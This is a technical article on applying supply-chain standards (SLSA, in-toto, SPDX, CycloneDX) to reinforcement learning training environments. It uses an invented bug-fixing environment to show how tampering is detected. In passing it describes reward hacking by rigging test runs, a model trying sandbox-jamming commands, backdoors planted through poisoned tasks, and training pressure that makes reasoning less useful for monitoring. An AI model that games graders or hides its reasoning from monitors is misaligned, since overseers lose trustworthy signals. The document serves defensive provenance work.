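# Adapting SLSA, in-toto and software bill-of-materials standards to reinforcement learning environments

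## The parts of a training environment and the records meant to describe them

A reinforcement learning environment is a package of software and data in which developers train an AI model by trial and error. It contains tasks for the model to attempt, a sandbox (an isolated computer system) to work in, tools to use, and a grader, the code that turns each attempt into a number called the reward. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns reward, so anyone who can alter the package can alter what the model learns without modifying the model directly.

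Makers of ordinary software have a related problem. They assemble programs from components that other people wrote, so an attacker who compromises one component can reach everyone who uses software built with it. Since about 2010 they have developed standards for recording what a piece of software contains and how it was built. The relevant ones here are in-toto, SLSA, SPDX and CycloneDX. Their designers had ordinary programs in mind, and how much of a training environment the same records can describe is an open question.

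### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle. The system gives the model a task, and the model attempts it, often over many steps, running commands and reading the results. The grader then scores the attempt. The attempt, with its actions and its score (the reward), is called a rollout. A training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. The next cycle uses this slightly changed model. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

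*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect ran this loop for a 106-billion-parameter model. An inference service runs the model to produce rollouts, a trainer computes the weight updates, and an orchestrator sends rollouts to the trainer and new weights to the inference service. At step 0, the starting weights θ₀ produce a batch of rollouts, the trainer computes a gradient g₀ from them, and the new weights are θ₁ = θ₀ − g₀. To keep the hardware busy, the inference service loads new weights without waiting for slow rollouts to finish, so a single rollout may come from several successive versions of the model.

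The environments are separate from this machinery. Each is an installable Python package with a dataset of tasks, a procedure for running an attempt, and one or more reward functions that the package combines by weight. Prime Intellect also runs an open registry, the Environments Hub, where outside researchers can publish their own environments. A training team can install an environment much as a programmer installs a library, so the comparison with the software supply chain is fairly literal.

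### The example: repo-repair

An invented environment called repo-repair will serve as the running example. It trains a model to fix bugs in software repositories, and it has these parts:

- a container image, meaning a frozen file system with an operating system and the software that the tasks need;
- third-party Python packages, which the grader and the tools import;
- 1,000 tasks, each with a repository snapshot, an instruction and a set of hidden tests that the model never sees;
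- a grader script, which runs the hidden tests and computes the reward;
- a judge model, which is a language model that the grader calls over another company's API to rate the quality of the fix from 0 to 1;
- a sandbox configuration, which sets time and memory limits, network access and permitted commands.

The tasks follow a common pattern. In *SWE-World* (2026), a task consists of a repository, a base commit (the exact version to start from), a problem statement and unit tests, and the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. In repo-repair the judge model has a say as well:

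reward = 0.8 × T + 0.2 × J

T is 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 if any fails, and J is the judge's score. A fix that passes the tests receives a reward of at least 0.8 and one that fails receives at most 0.2, so a failed fix never ranks above a working one, whatever the judge's score. But if every attempt at a hard task fails, T is 0 for all of them and their rewards differ only because of J.

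Real environments are larger. Prime Intellect hosted more than 20,000 container images for its software engineering tasks, with repositories already installed. Environments also commonly use judge models. In Prime Intellect's mathematics environment, a language model rechecks every answer that the rule-based check marks wrong.

### How a changed grader or task changes the model

Suppose the model makes four attempts at one repo-repair task. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the group's average and reinforce the attempts that scored above it. Now suppose someone changes one line of the grader so that a crashed test run counts as a pass.

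| Attempt | T | J | Reward | Against average | Reward, altered grader | Against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Fails, tidy code | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fails, average code | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Crashes the test run | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | +0.3 |

Training with the original grader makes the crash less likely, while training with the altered one makes it more likely and weakens the training signal for the real fix. Over thousands of updates the model may well learn to break the tests, and nothing in its weights would identify the line that caused this.

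*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this kind of damage in an experiment. (In machine learning, "verifier" is a common name for the grader, but in supply-chain standards it means whoever checks an attestation, so "grader" is safer here.) The researchers built an exact grader and seven degraded copies, each with a fault at one stage of the reward calculation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each degraded copy while the exact grader scored every rollout in the background. One over-lenient grader lowered the model's true reward in every replication run, compared with training on the exact reward, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient grader, built differently, did more harm. The model was small and the faults were artificial, but the design isolates the grader as the cause, which is rarely possible when faults occur by accident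 in real training runs.

An attacker can implant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) by changing the tasks but not the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), about 200 poisoned prompts were enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

Even the sandbox configuration can influence training. When a sandbox fails, Prime Intellect's system drops that attempt from training, which is a sensible way to keep broken machines from distorting the reward. Someone who lowered a memory limit in repo-repair could therefore remove solutions that need a lot of memory from the training data without changing the grader or the tasks.

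### Digests, signatures and the four standards

A digest is a short string that a mathematical function computes from a file, and people use it to check that they have the right file. Changing one byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest under a modern function such as SHA-256. LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface, was compromised in March 2026. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists SHA-256 digests of the releases LiteLLM had audited, so that users can compare their copies. Digests are harder to use for parts of an environment that change over time or sit on someone else's servers.

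A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The holder of a private key signs the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the content has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that the content is harmless. In October 2026 attackers got into LiteLLM again, and according to the company, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

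Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from, what produced it and which inputs were used. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact identified by its digest. Provenance often takes this form. A bill of materials, or BOM, is a machine-readable inventory of components and the relationships between them. SLSA's documentation compares a software BOM (SBOM) to an ingredient label, and SLSA to the food safety rules that make the label credible.

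The in-toto *Statement layer specification* is part of a framework, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, for making signed statements (attestations) about the steps that produce software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, defines levels of assurance about how a package was written and built, and recommends in-toto's format for the evidence. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, is a bill-of-materials format that grew out of software licensing. CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials format from the security non-profit OWASP, covers components, the outside services that software calls, and the manufacturing process. The four standards can be combined. For example, a CycloneDX inventory can be included in an in-toto attestation.

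### What investigators need to know

Suppose a lab has trained several models on repo-repair and then learns that someone may have poisoned it, that is, deliberately altered it to teach the models something the lab did not intend. The investigators will have three questions, and a record is useful to the extent that it helps answer them.

Investigators need to know the exact content of each part of the environment on the day of training, including the packages that other packages pulled in. A label such as "repo-repair, version 2" is not enough, because someone could have replaced a file without changing the version number. The record also needs to predate any breach, as the case of Mercor, a company that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, shows. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, linked the breach of Mercor to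 the March compromise of LiteLLM and described unconfirmed reports that it had exposed customers' datasets. The reports concern theft, and nobody has reported altered data. But to rule out alteration, a customer would need digests made before the breach and stored where the intruders could not reach them.

Ordinary software is usually produced by a person and a build system, but the parts of a training environment are increasingly produced by another model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using agents to turn repository changes into training tasks. An agent inspected the source, tests and configuration to work out how to build and run them, and other models then checked, among other things, whether the hidden tests enforced the behaviour the task asked for. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes agents that build environments interactively on the infrastructure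 DeepSeek uses for training. The system saves the state of a session directly as a reusable environment, with no separate process for building images. This is efficient, but it leaves an investigator without the build recipe that provenance records usually point to. A useful record would have to name the agent, its model version and its instructions, and list the checks the result went through.

**Which runs and checkpoints used it?** Two accidents at large labs show why this record matters. In the first, OpenAI found that its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the cause was a reward signal for one optional personality that happened to favour creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7%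 of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to the other modes. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the habit too, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a second accident, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the reward function. A model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring it. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Record-keeping alone would probably not have exposed either fault, but once someone had found the error, a record linking each reward function to its runs would have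 let them look up the affected models.

### Where tampering can enter

Someone could alter an environment at any of six points. The last column below gives approximate matches from SLSA's list of supply-chain threats, which runs from A (a dishonest producer) to I (misuse of the finished software).

| Point | What happens there | Possible tampering in repo-repair | SLSA threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoring | People or agents write tasks, tests and grader code | An author writes hidden tests that a wrong fix can pass | A, B |
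| Review | Someone approves a change to the source | An intruder with a stolen account approves a new judge prompt | B, C |
| Packaging | A builder turns source into an image and a package | The build fetches the grader from a different repository | D, E |
| Storage | A registry holds the result | An intruder replaces the image behind a familiar name | F, G |
| Loading | The training job fetches the environment | The job installs a package with a similar name | G, H |
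| Execution | Rollouts run and the grader scores them | The model interferes with the test run | I |

SLSA is most useful for the middle rows of the table. According to its documentation, it does not directly address dishonest producers or packages with deceptive names, and it does not address misuse at all. Each third-party package in repo-repair has its own supply chain with the same points of entry, and SLSA rates each package separately from its dependencies.

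One attack can pass through several of these points, as the October compromise of LiteLLM did. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that someone at the company committed to a public repository in May and that nobody revoked. The attacker used the key to reach an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, and from there the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then tried to get approval for a change that would make the release system pull its code from a malicious repository. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and push the change anyway. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to ship fixes faster. This let the attacker start the release with one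 stolen token and approve it with another.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI, the public Python package registry, for under two hours, and the container images for about two hours and forty minutes. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) notes that general-purpose labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images during that time, so a training job that pulled the stable version would have received the malware. The code ran whenever any Python process started on the machine. In repo-repair, where a library like LiteLLM could plausibly handle the calls to the judge model, those processes would include the grader. The malware stole credentials, and no one has reported that it changed any rewards, though code in that position could have.

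During execution, the threat may come from the model itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub, with a reward only when the tests passed. The logs showed the model trying commands that make files impossible to modify, which can jam the sandbox or rig the test run, and the paper concludes that such a setup needs a filter on what the model may run. The model could have tried these commands even if every file matched its digest when the job loaded it. Checking digests at load time would also miss a change to the judge model in repo-repair, which its provider can replace halfway through a training run without changing the API name.

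## Fixing the identity of images, graders and task data

All four standards can identify an artifact by its digest, which works only if the artifact consists of fixed bytes. Every part of repo-repair does, but the judge model is stored on its provider's servers, where the team training on repo-repair cannot hash it.

### Labels and digests

A container image usually has a tag, such as repo-repair:stable, and a digest. The registry maps the tag to an image, and anyone with permission to push can map it to a different one, as happened with LiteLLM's "main-stable" tag. Harbor's *Tag Immutability Rules* (this Harbor is a container registry, unrelated to the environment framework discussed below) explains that the underlying registry software does not enforce the link between a tag and a digest, but an administrator can add a rule that stops chosen tags from moving.

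An image consists of layers, which are archives of files, and a short document that lists the digest of each layer. The image digest is the SHA-256 hash of that document, so changing one file changes its layer's digest, the document and the image digest. A training job that requests the repo-repair image by digest gets that exact image or an error. If an image has versions for several processor types, each version has its own digest, and the record should give the digest of the version that the machines ran.

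A digest identifies the result of a build, but the same build script can produce a different result a month later. Hugging Face's *Packaging & Deploying* includes a template for OpenEnv, an open-source framework for environments. The template's Dockerfile (the script that builds an image) starts from a base image tagged "latest" and installs the package versions in a lock file if there is one. Otherwise, it chooses versions during the build.

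Git commit identifiers are digests too. Each covers all the files in the repository at that point and the identifiers of the preceding commits, so naming a task's base commit fixes its starting files. A branch name, like an image tag, can later point to different content. Most repositories compute commit identifiers with SHA-1, an older function for which researchers published a deliberate collision (two different files with the same digest) in 2017, so it is safer to record a SHA-256 digest of the files as well.

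Python packages usually declare their dependencies as ranges of versions. Brown's *verifiers 0.4.1* (2026), a release of the library that Prime Intellect's environments use, lists 21 dependencies in its metadata, only one of them with an exact version. It accepts version 0.8.0 or later of math-verify, which checks mathematical answers, so someone who installs the same release of verifiers in two different months may get different answer-checking code. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, normally with the digest of each download.

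Hugging Face stores datasets in Git repositories, so a commit can identify a revision. A script that gives only the dataset's name gets the newest revision. Conversely, a digest can change when the tasks have not. For example, converting repo-repair's instructions to another file format changes the bytes but not the instructions. Dataverse, software for research-data repositories, gives each file a checksum and adds a "Universal Numerical Fingerprint" for tables, which depends on the values, not the file format. Dataverse's file checksum uses MD5, which is adequate for detecting accidental damage but too weak against an attacker who can prepare two files with the same checksum in advance.

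### One digest for a thousand tasks

The simplest way to cover all of repo-repair's tasks with one digest is a file manifest, a text file with one line for each task file, giving its path and SHA-256 digest. The packager sorts the lines by path, because different machines list files in different orders, and then hashes the manifest. If anyone changes, adds, removes or renames a file, the manifest's digest changes, and comparing the old and new manifests shows which files differ.

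A Merkle tree reaches a single digest in stages. The packager hashes each task, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one digest, the root, remains. For four tasks, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

h₁ = H(task 1), h₂ = H(task 2), h₃ = H(task 3), h₄ = H(task 4)

A = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), B = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(A ‖ B)

Suppose someone rewrites a hidden test in task 3. The digests below are invented and cut to two characters.

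| Digest | Covers | Recorded | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | Tasks 1–4 | 9c | 41 |
| A | Tasks 1–2 | 5e | 5e |
| B | Tasks 3–4 | d7 | 08 |
| h₃ | Task 3 | 2b | f6 |
| h₄ | Task 4 | 73 | 73 |

The roots differ, so something has changed. A matches, so tasks 1 and 2 are unchanged, but B differs. Under B, only h₃ differs, so the change is in task 3. If each task is its own small tree, with separate digests for the repository snapshot, the instruction and the hidden tests, the same search traces the change to the tests.

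For 1,000 tasks the search takes ten steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This saves little time in practice, because a computer compares 1,000 digests almost instantly and must still rehash every task file first. A sorted file manifest is enough for most teams.

The tree is more useful when the tasks are secret. A vendor can prove that task 3 belongs to the set by handing over task 3, h₄ and A. The customer computes h₃, then B, then the root, and compares the result with the root the vendor published earlier. With 1,000 tasks, the proof needs about ten digests of 32 bytes each, and the customer sees none of the other tasks. Real implementations put different prefixes before tasks and pairs so nobody can pass off a pair as a task. If the tasks are short enough to guess, the packager should add a random value to each so that an outsider can't confirm a guess by hashing it.

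Hashing each file separately also reduces the amount of data uploaded in an update. The security company Dreadnode does this in its dataset registry, where publishing a new version uploads only the files the registry does not already have.

### Signing a list of task files

The Open Source Security Foundation designed a format for signing the file manifests of AI models. A released model is a directory of large weight files and a few configuration files. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the names and digests, and computes one overall digest from the list. It puts the list in an in-toto statement, signs the statement, and saves the result as a separate file. To check a copy, the user's tool hashes the files again and reports a failure if any file has changed, is missing, or isn't on the list.

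The procedure works for files other than weights, so a publisher could sign repo-repair's task directory with it today. It suits task sets less well than models, partly because task sets can have many more files. A model may have a few dozen files, while 1,000 repository snapshots with 2,000 files each would need two million entries, or about 300 megabytes at 150 bytes per entry. Packing each task into an archive cuts that to 1,000 entries. But archives store timestamps and a file order, so packing the same task twice can give different digests unless the packager keeps the timestamps and order the same.

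Source repositories also contain things that model directories rarely do. Many use symbolic links (files that point to other files), which the tool rejects by default. The tool can skip Git's own records. This is harmless for a model directory, but in a bug-fixing task the Git history may contain the later commit that fixed the bug, and anyone who added that commit would give the model the answer. The list also omits file permissions, so if a hidden test script lost its permission to run, every attempt at that task could fail even though every digest matched.

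A training job that loads only 200 of the 1,000 tasks would fail the standard check because the other 800 files are missing. The job would instead have to check the signature on the list and then the entries for the 200 tasks it loaded. None of this is difficult to program, and a version of the format for task sets would mainly need to define rules for archives, links, permissions and subsets.

### How registries name environment versions

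The places where labs get open environments, such as Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, differ considerably in how firmly they fix a version. According to Hugging Face, developers publish OpenEnv environments as Spaces, its hosted applications, and each Space is both a Git repository and a container image. Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Developers use Harbor for both testing and training, and Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* covers training.

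| System | What users get by default | Most exact identifier | Can the content behind that identifier change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments Hub | Newest version | Version number | Apparently not |
| OpenEnv | Current state of the Space | Git commit | No, but the usual loading command does not ask for one |
| Harbor | Version tagged "latest" | SHA-256 digest | No |

Harbor has the strongest arrangement. Since an upgrade announced in March (Harbor, 2026), every published task or dataset has had a digest, a revision number and optional tags. According to Harbor's *Publishing a dataset*, a dataset is defined by a file, in effect a manifest, that lists each task's name and the SHA-256 digest of its archive. An optional script for combining rewards across tasks also has a digest. The "latest" tag moves with each publication, and it is unclear from the guide whether a publisher can reassign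 a tag such as "v1.0", so a lab that wants to be certain which version it gets should load by digest. Meridian Labs' *Datasets* shows how to do this in Inspect Harbor, a tool for running Harbor datasets, where "latest" is again the default.

A task digest in Harbor may not fix the sandbox. Tasks typically define their sandbox with a Dockerfile, and the digest fixes only the text of that file. If the file starts from a base image tagged "latest", two labs with identical task digests can train in different sandboxes. The record for repo-repair therefore needs the digest of the built image as well as the task digest. Harbor also lets organisations run their own registries, where specifying a commit for a task is optional. If the commit is missing, Harbor uses whatever is on the repository's default branch. Harbor advises giving full commit identifiers.

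According to Prime Intellect, authors on the Environments Hub set the version number, and each push creates a new version while the old ones stay available. Prime Intellect's *env push*, a guide on a third-party documentation site, lists an "already exists" error for authors who reuse a number. That suggests a published version cannot change, but a lab should test this before relying on it. The commands in Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment* use version numbers rather than digests, so the lab would have to hash the package after downloading it. That digest may not cover the tasks, because the package contains a function that prepares the environment when training starts. If this function downloads a dataset from elsewhere, the tasks can change while the package stays the same.

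OpenEnv leaves the most to the user. The example in Hugging Face's *openenv.yaml* has six fields, none of which gives the environment's version. According to Hugging Face's *CLI*, a push goes to the default branch unless the author asks for a review first. The loading function in Hugging Face's *Core API* takes the name of a Space but not a revision, although users who run the environment without Docker can choose a commit by overriding the source address. A team that loads an environment by name on Monday and again on Friday may get two different graders without any warning. Investigators could probably recover each day's source from the Git history if someone had recorded when the job loaded it. The image is harder to recover because the build may have used packages that have since changed.

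Version numbers can also confuse people even when software can tell the versions apart. Terminal-Bench's *Dataset Registry* lists versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 of its core dataset. Both have 80 tasks, and the registry describes both as the set used at launch, though the entry for 0.1.1 also mentions a recent patch. Terminal-Bench stored a commit identifier with each entry, which distinguishes the two versions.

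### Parts with no fixed bytes

A dated model identifier is the closest equivalent to a digest for a judge model behind an API. Many providers offer one alongside a general name that moves to newer versions. The customer can't verify that the identifier always refers to the same model. A provider could change its serving software or numerical precision without changing the identifier, and it will eventually retire the model.

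Recorded responses are better evidence. If the lab logs each prompt to the judge with its settings and answer, and hashes the log, investigators can recompute every reward in the run from T and the recorded J. They cannot score a new attempt this way, because the log has no answer for it. The verifiers library already keeps some of what they would need. Prime Intellect describes a record of each call to a model provider, with the model's name, sampling settings, timing and any error.

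A lab can also send the judge the same 50 old attempts every day and watch for a jump in the scores, which would show that something had changed but not what. Or it can run an open-weight judge on its own machines and hash the weights. This gives the strongest record, but the lab has to pay for the hardware and may have to accept a weaker judge.

Live websites raise the same problem on a larger scale. An environment that trains a model to use the web can replay saved pages, but these return nothing when the model clicks on something nobody recorded, and they do not respond to a purchase or a login as the real site would. A working copy of the site hosted in a container stays interactive and has a digest, but it gradually stops resembling the original. Sometimes the whole environment is a live service, as in one of the OpenEnv examples from Hugging Face, which connects directly to a public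 server. A team training that way has no copy of the grader or the tasks to hash, and can record only what the server sent back.

Some environments install packages when a rollout starts. Harbor's documentation includes sample code for adding an agent (the program that lets the model act in the sandbox) that runs installation commands without version numbers. The installed software may then differ between rollouts even though the image digest is the same. During the October compromise, a job that installed LiteLLM afresh for each rollout could have had a few hundred infected rollouts among thousands of clean ones. Installing everything when building the image avoids this, but the image then lacks later security fixes. If installing software is part of the task, the lab can run a private copy of the package index frozen at a certain date, but the model then can't install anything newer.

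Procedurally generated tasks come from a program that writes new ones during training, such as one that inserts random bugs into working code. Recording the generator's digest and its random seed, the number it starts from, takes almost no space, but the same seed gives the same tasks only with the same supporting software. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, does not guarantee that its current random generator will produce the same sequence in later versions, so the record should also include the lock file. If several workers draw from one generator, the order of the tasks also depends on the order in which they request them. Hashing each task as the generator produces it takes little compute and lets investigators check whether a regenerated task matches the original. When the generator is a language model behind an API, a seed is rarely enough to reproduce a task, so the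 lab has to keep the tasks themselves.

Seeds also control random choices inside an environment, such as which files a task starts with. OpenEnv's standard reset function accepts an optional seed, but the sample environment in the packaging guide defines a reset that takes none, so a record should state whether the environment uses the seed it receives. A working seed fixes only the environment's own choices, not the model's actions, which the inference servers sample separately. A hidden test that finishes just within its time limit on one machine may also exceed it on a slower one, which changes T from 1 to 0 even though every digest and seed is the same.

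## How in-toto records the steps that produce an environment

A digest lets a lab check that it has the right copy of repo-repair's hidden tests. It doesn't show who wrote them, whether anyone reviewed them, or whether the reviewed version went into the package. in-toto can record this history. Its original system, from 2016, lets a project state in advance which steps should produce its software, so users can check afterwards that the right people carried them out. Its newer attestation format can hold many kinds of signed claim. According to in-toto's *Specifications*, the original system will adopt this format in a future version.

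### Inside an attestation

in-toto divides an attestation into layers. The innermost is the predicate, which is the claim itself. A statement ties the predicate to one or more artifacts, called subjects, and an envelope adds the signatures. Here is a statement about repo-repair's grader, with invented digests. The angle brackets stand in for two longer identifiers that in-toto defines.

```json
{
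  "_type": "<in-toto Statement v1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "src/grader/score.py",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c40e..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<in-toto link v0.3>",
  "predicate": {
    "name": "review",
    "materials": [
      { "name": "src/grader/score.py",
        "digest": { "sha256": "c40e..." } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The predicate type determines which fields the predicate contains. This one is a link, which records a single step, here called review. The materials (the files that went in) have the same digest as the subject (the file that came out), so the reviewer left the grader unchanged. A link can also hold the command, its output and details of the machine.

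The signer's tool encodes the statement and puts it in the envelope with a label for its format and a list of signatures. The signatures also cover the label, as Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* notes, so nobody can present the signed bytes as a different kind of document. An optional outer layer, the bundle, groups several attestations in one file.

According to in-toto, consumers match an attestation to a file purely by digest. If someone renames score.py, its attestations still apply. They also apply to any other file with the same bytes, which matters for very small files. All empty files have the same digest, so a signed review of one empty file would also cover an empty file that an attacker substitutes for a hidden test. To catch this substitution, a consumer has to check the file's name as well.

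A subject can list digests from several algorithms, and a match on any one of them is enough. If it lists both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest, a consumer who accepts either gets only the security of SHA-1. According to in-toto's *Releases*, since version 1.1.0 the digest field can also hold other identifiers that never change. A dated name for the judge model would qualify only if the provider guaranteed that the model behind it stayed the same.

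### A layout for repo-repair

Each attestation covers one step, and an attacker can tamper with the software between steps. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali et al., 2019) gives the example of Linux Mint, whose users downloaded a modified disk image after attackers broke into a web server. Every package in the image had a signature, but the users' machines did not check the image as a whole.

In-toto uses a signed plan called a layout. The project owner writes the layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each step, and rules about each step's input and output files. The person or automated script that carries out a step, called a functionary, signs a record of it called a link. The user, or client, then compares the links with the layout.

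The layout below is for repo-repair and is written in shorthand instead of in-toto's JSON. The src folder contains the source files and a manifest that lists the digest of every other file. The build step produces the container image and packs it into one archive with the tasks and the grader.

```
author-task    signed by: author
  materials    DISALLOW *
  products     CREATE src/*
               DISALLOW *

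review         signed by: reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 (threshold 2)
  materials    MATCH src/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM author-task
               DISALLOW *
  products     MATCH src/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM author-task
               DISALLOW *

build-image    signed by: build server
  materials    MATCH src/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM review
               DISALLOW *
  products     CREATE repo-repair.tar
               DISALLOW *

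test-grader    signed by: test server
  materials    REQUIRE repo-repair.tar
               MATCH repo-repair.tar WITH PRODUCTS FROM build-image
               DISALLOW *
  products     CREATE results.json
               DISALLOW *

publish        signed by: release manager
  materials    REQUIRE repo-repair.tar
               REQUIRE results.json
               MATCH repo-repair.tar WITH PRODUCTS FROM build-image
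               MATCH results.json WITH PRODUCTS FROM test-grader
               DISALLOW *
  products     REQUIRE repo-repair.tar
               MATCH repo-repair.tar WITH PRODUCTS FROM build-image
               DISALLOW *

inspection     run by the client: unpack the archive, check the manifest
  materials    MATCH repo-repair.tar WITH PRODUCTS FROM publish
               DISALLOW repo-repair.tar
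  products     MATCH src/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM review
               DISALLOW src/*
```

The client's tool puts all the files in a link into a queue and applies the rules in order. CREATE removes files that are new in this step, and MATCH removes files whose digests match those in another step's link. REQUIRE checks that a named file is in the queue. DISALLOW makes verification fail if any file it covers is still in the queue. The specification, in-toto (2023), recommends ending every list with "DISALLOW *", because the tool otherwise allows any files left in the queue.

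The layout also has an expiry date and can specify the command expected at each step. If the recorded command differs, in-toto only gives a warning, because people often run the same tool with different options and anyone with a stolen key could forge the recorded command.

### Verification, and a swapped test

When a lab downloads repo-repair, its tool first checks the layout's signature against the project owner's public key, and then checks the expiry date. It loads the functionaries' keys from the layout and collects the links for each step. It discards any link that has an invalid signature or is signed with a key that the layout doesn't list for that step. Verification fails if fewer than two valid links remain for the review, or if any other step has none. Otherwise the tool applies the steps' rules to the links, then runs the inspection and applies its rules. The inspection comes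 last so that the tool runs commands only on files that an authorised functionary produced.

Suppose an intruder gets into the file server after the review and replaces a hidden test for task 417 with one that a wrong fix can pass. The build server then records the files it receives.

| File | Digest after review | Digest at build | Does MATCH remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/grader/score.py | c40e | c40e | Yes |
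| src/tasks/417/instruction.md | 77b1 | 77b1 | Yes |
| src/tasks/417/tests/test_fix.py | a91c | 5d02 | No |

The altered test stays in the queue, so the "DISALLOW *" rule applies to it and verification fails. Investigators also learn roughly when the change happened, because the reviewers signed for a91c and the build server signed for 5d02. In the algorithm that Torres-Arias and colleagues published, a mismatch made the MATCH rule itself fail. Under the 2023 specification, a mismatch only leaves the file in the queue, so a layout without the final DISALLOW rule would accept the altered test.

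The same rules catch an added file but not a deleted one. If the intruder removes test_fix.py, the build link doesn't list it, and every file the link does list still matches. A REQUIRE rule would catch this, but each rule takes one exact file name, which is impractical for 1,000 tasks. In the layout above, the inspection catches the deletion by comparing the unpacked files with the manifest.

A stronger attacker who controlled the build server and its key could sign a link that gives a91c while packing the altered test. All the links would match, but the inspection would find 5d02 in the archive. It would not find a change inside the container image, such as a modified test runner that reports every test as passed, because the reviewers never signed for those files. The lab's only evidence of what is in the image is the build server's signed link.

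Verification at the end also comes too late to protect the test server, which has already run the archive's code. The specification suggests that functionaries check the links from earlier steps before they start work. This is sensible for an environment, because testing a grader means running it.

### Layouts that use newer attestations

Many build systems now issue SLSA provenance instead of links, but the original layout format doesn't support it. Two proposed enhancements, ITE-10 and ITE-11, would let a layout use any predicate type and check individual fields. Predicate types store their inputs and outputs in different places, so Melara (2025) revised ITE-10 to let the layout specify where they are. The revision also limits each step to one predicate type, which simplifies the checking software.

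A guest post published by SLSA (2025) demonstrates the approach on a JavaScript package, using realistic but synthetic attestations. One rule checks that the build system used the commit that passed the source check, and another checks the type of build system. The checking software then signs a summary of the result, so users can verify one attestation instead of three. The rules take names and versions as parameters, so a lab with hundreds of environments could reuse one set.

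For repo-repair, a field rule could require a passing test result. The layout above requires only that results.json exists, so a project owner would have to add an inspection that reads the file. But the software behind the demonstration is a prototype, and as of May 2025 in-toto warned against using it in production. For now, a lab can use the stable link format or write its own checks for the newer attestations.

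### Predicate types that fit an environment

in-toto's maintainers keep a set of vetted predicate types, most of which could describe some part of repo-repair.

| Predicate type | What it records | Possible use in repo-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Inputs, outputs and command of one step | Writing and reviewing tasks |
| SLSA provenance | How a builder made a package | The container image |
| Test result | Which tests passed or failed | Checks on the grader |
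| SCAI | A stated property, with evidence | Hidden tests absent from the sandbox |
| Runtime trace | Events that a monitor observed | Downloads during the build |
| Reference | Pointers to documents stored elsewhere | A private log of the judge's answers |
| SPDX, CycloneDX | A bill of materials | Packages in the image |

SCAI is the most flexible of these. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022) describes an assertion made up of an attribute, the target it applies to, the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for it. The paper's examples include compiler flags and execution inside protected hardware. A lab could use the same structure to assert that the model cannot read the hidden tests, with a scan of the sandbox as evidence. But if one vendor writes "tests hidden" and another writes "no test leakage", software can't match the two as the same claim.

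None of the vetted predicate types covers model training, datasets or reinforcement learning environments. According to the release notes in GitLab's *Go*, version 1.2.0 of the framework added predicates for SPDX 3 and simple verification results, but none for training. The open requests in in-toto's *Issues* in June 2024 didn't include a training predicate either. OpenSSF (2026) lists an October talk whose abstract describes AI models as still outside SLSA, in-toto and SBOMs.

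People outside the project have made proposals, and the research tool AIBoMGen already uses in-toto attestations for training runs. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in-toto predicates that record a training run's data, code, software, hyperparameters, hardware and output. A checkpoint would carry these claims, and a gate would allow, quarantine or block the checkpoint before use. The data entry includes how the run sampled its data, which would help an investigator find out whether the run used a poisoned task. A grader could be recorded under code, but the proposal has no specific place for a judge model or a reward formula. This position paper includes a plan for an evaluation but has no results yet.

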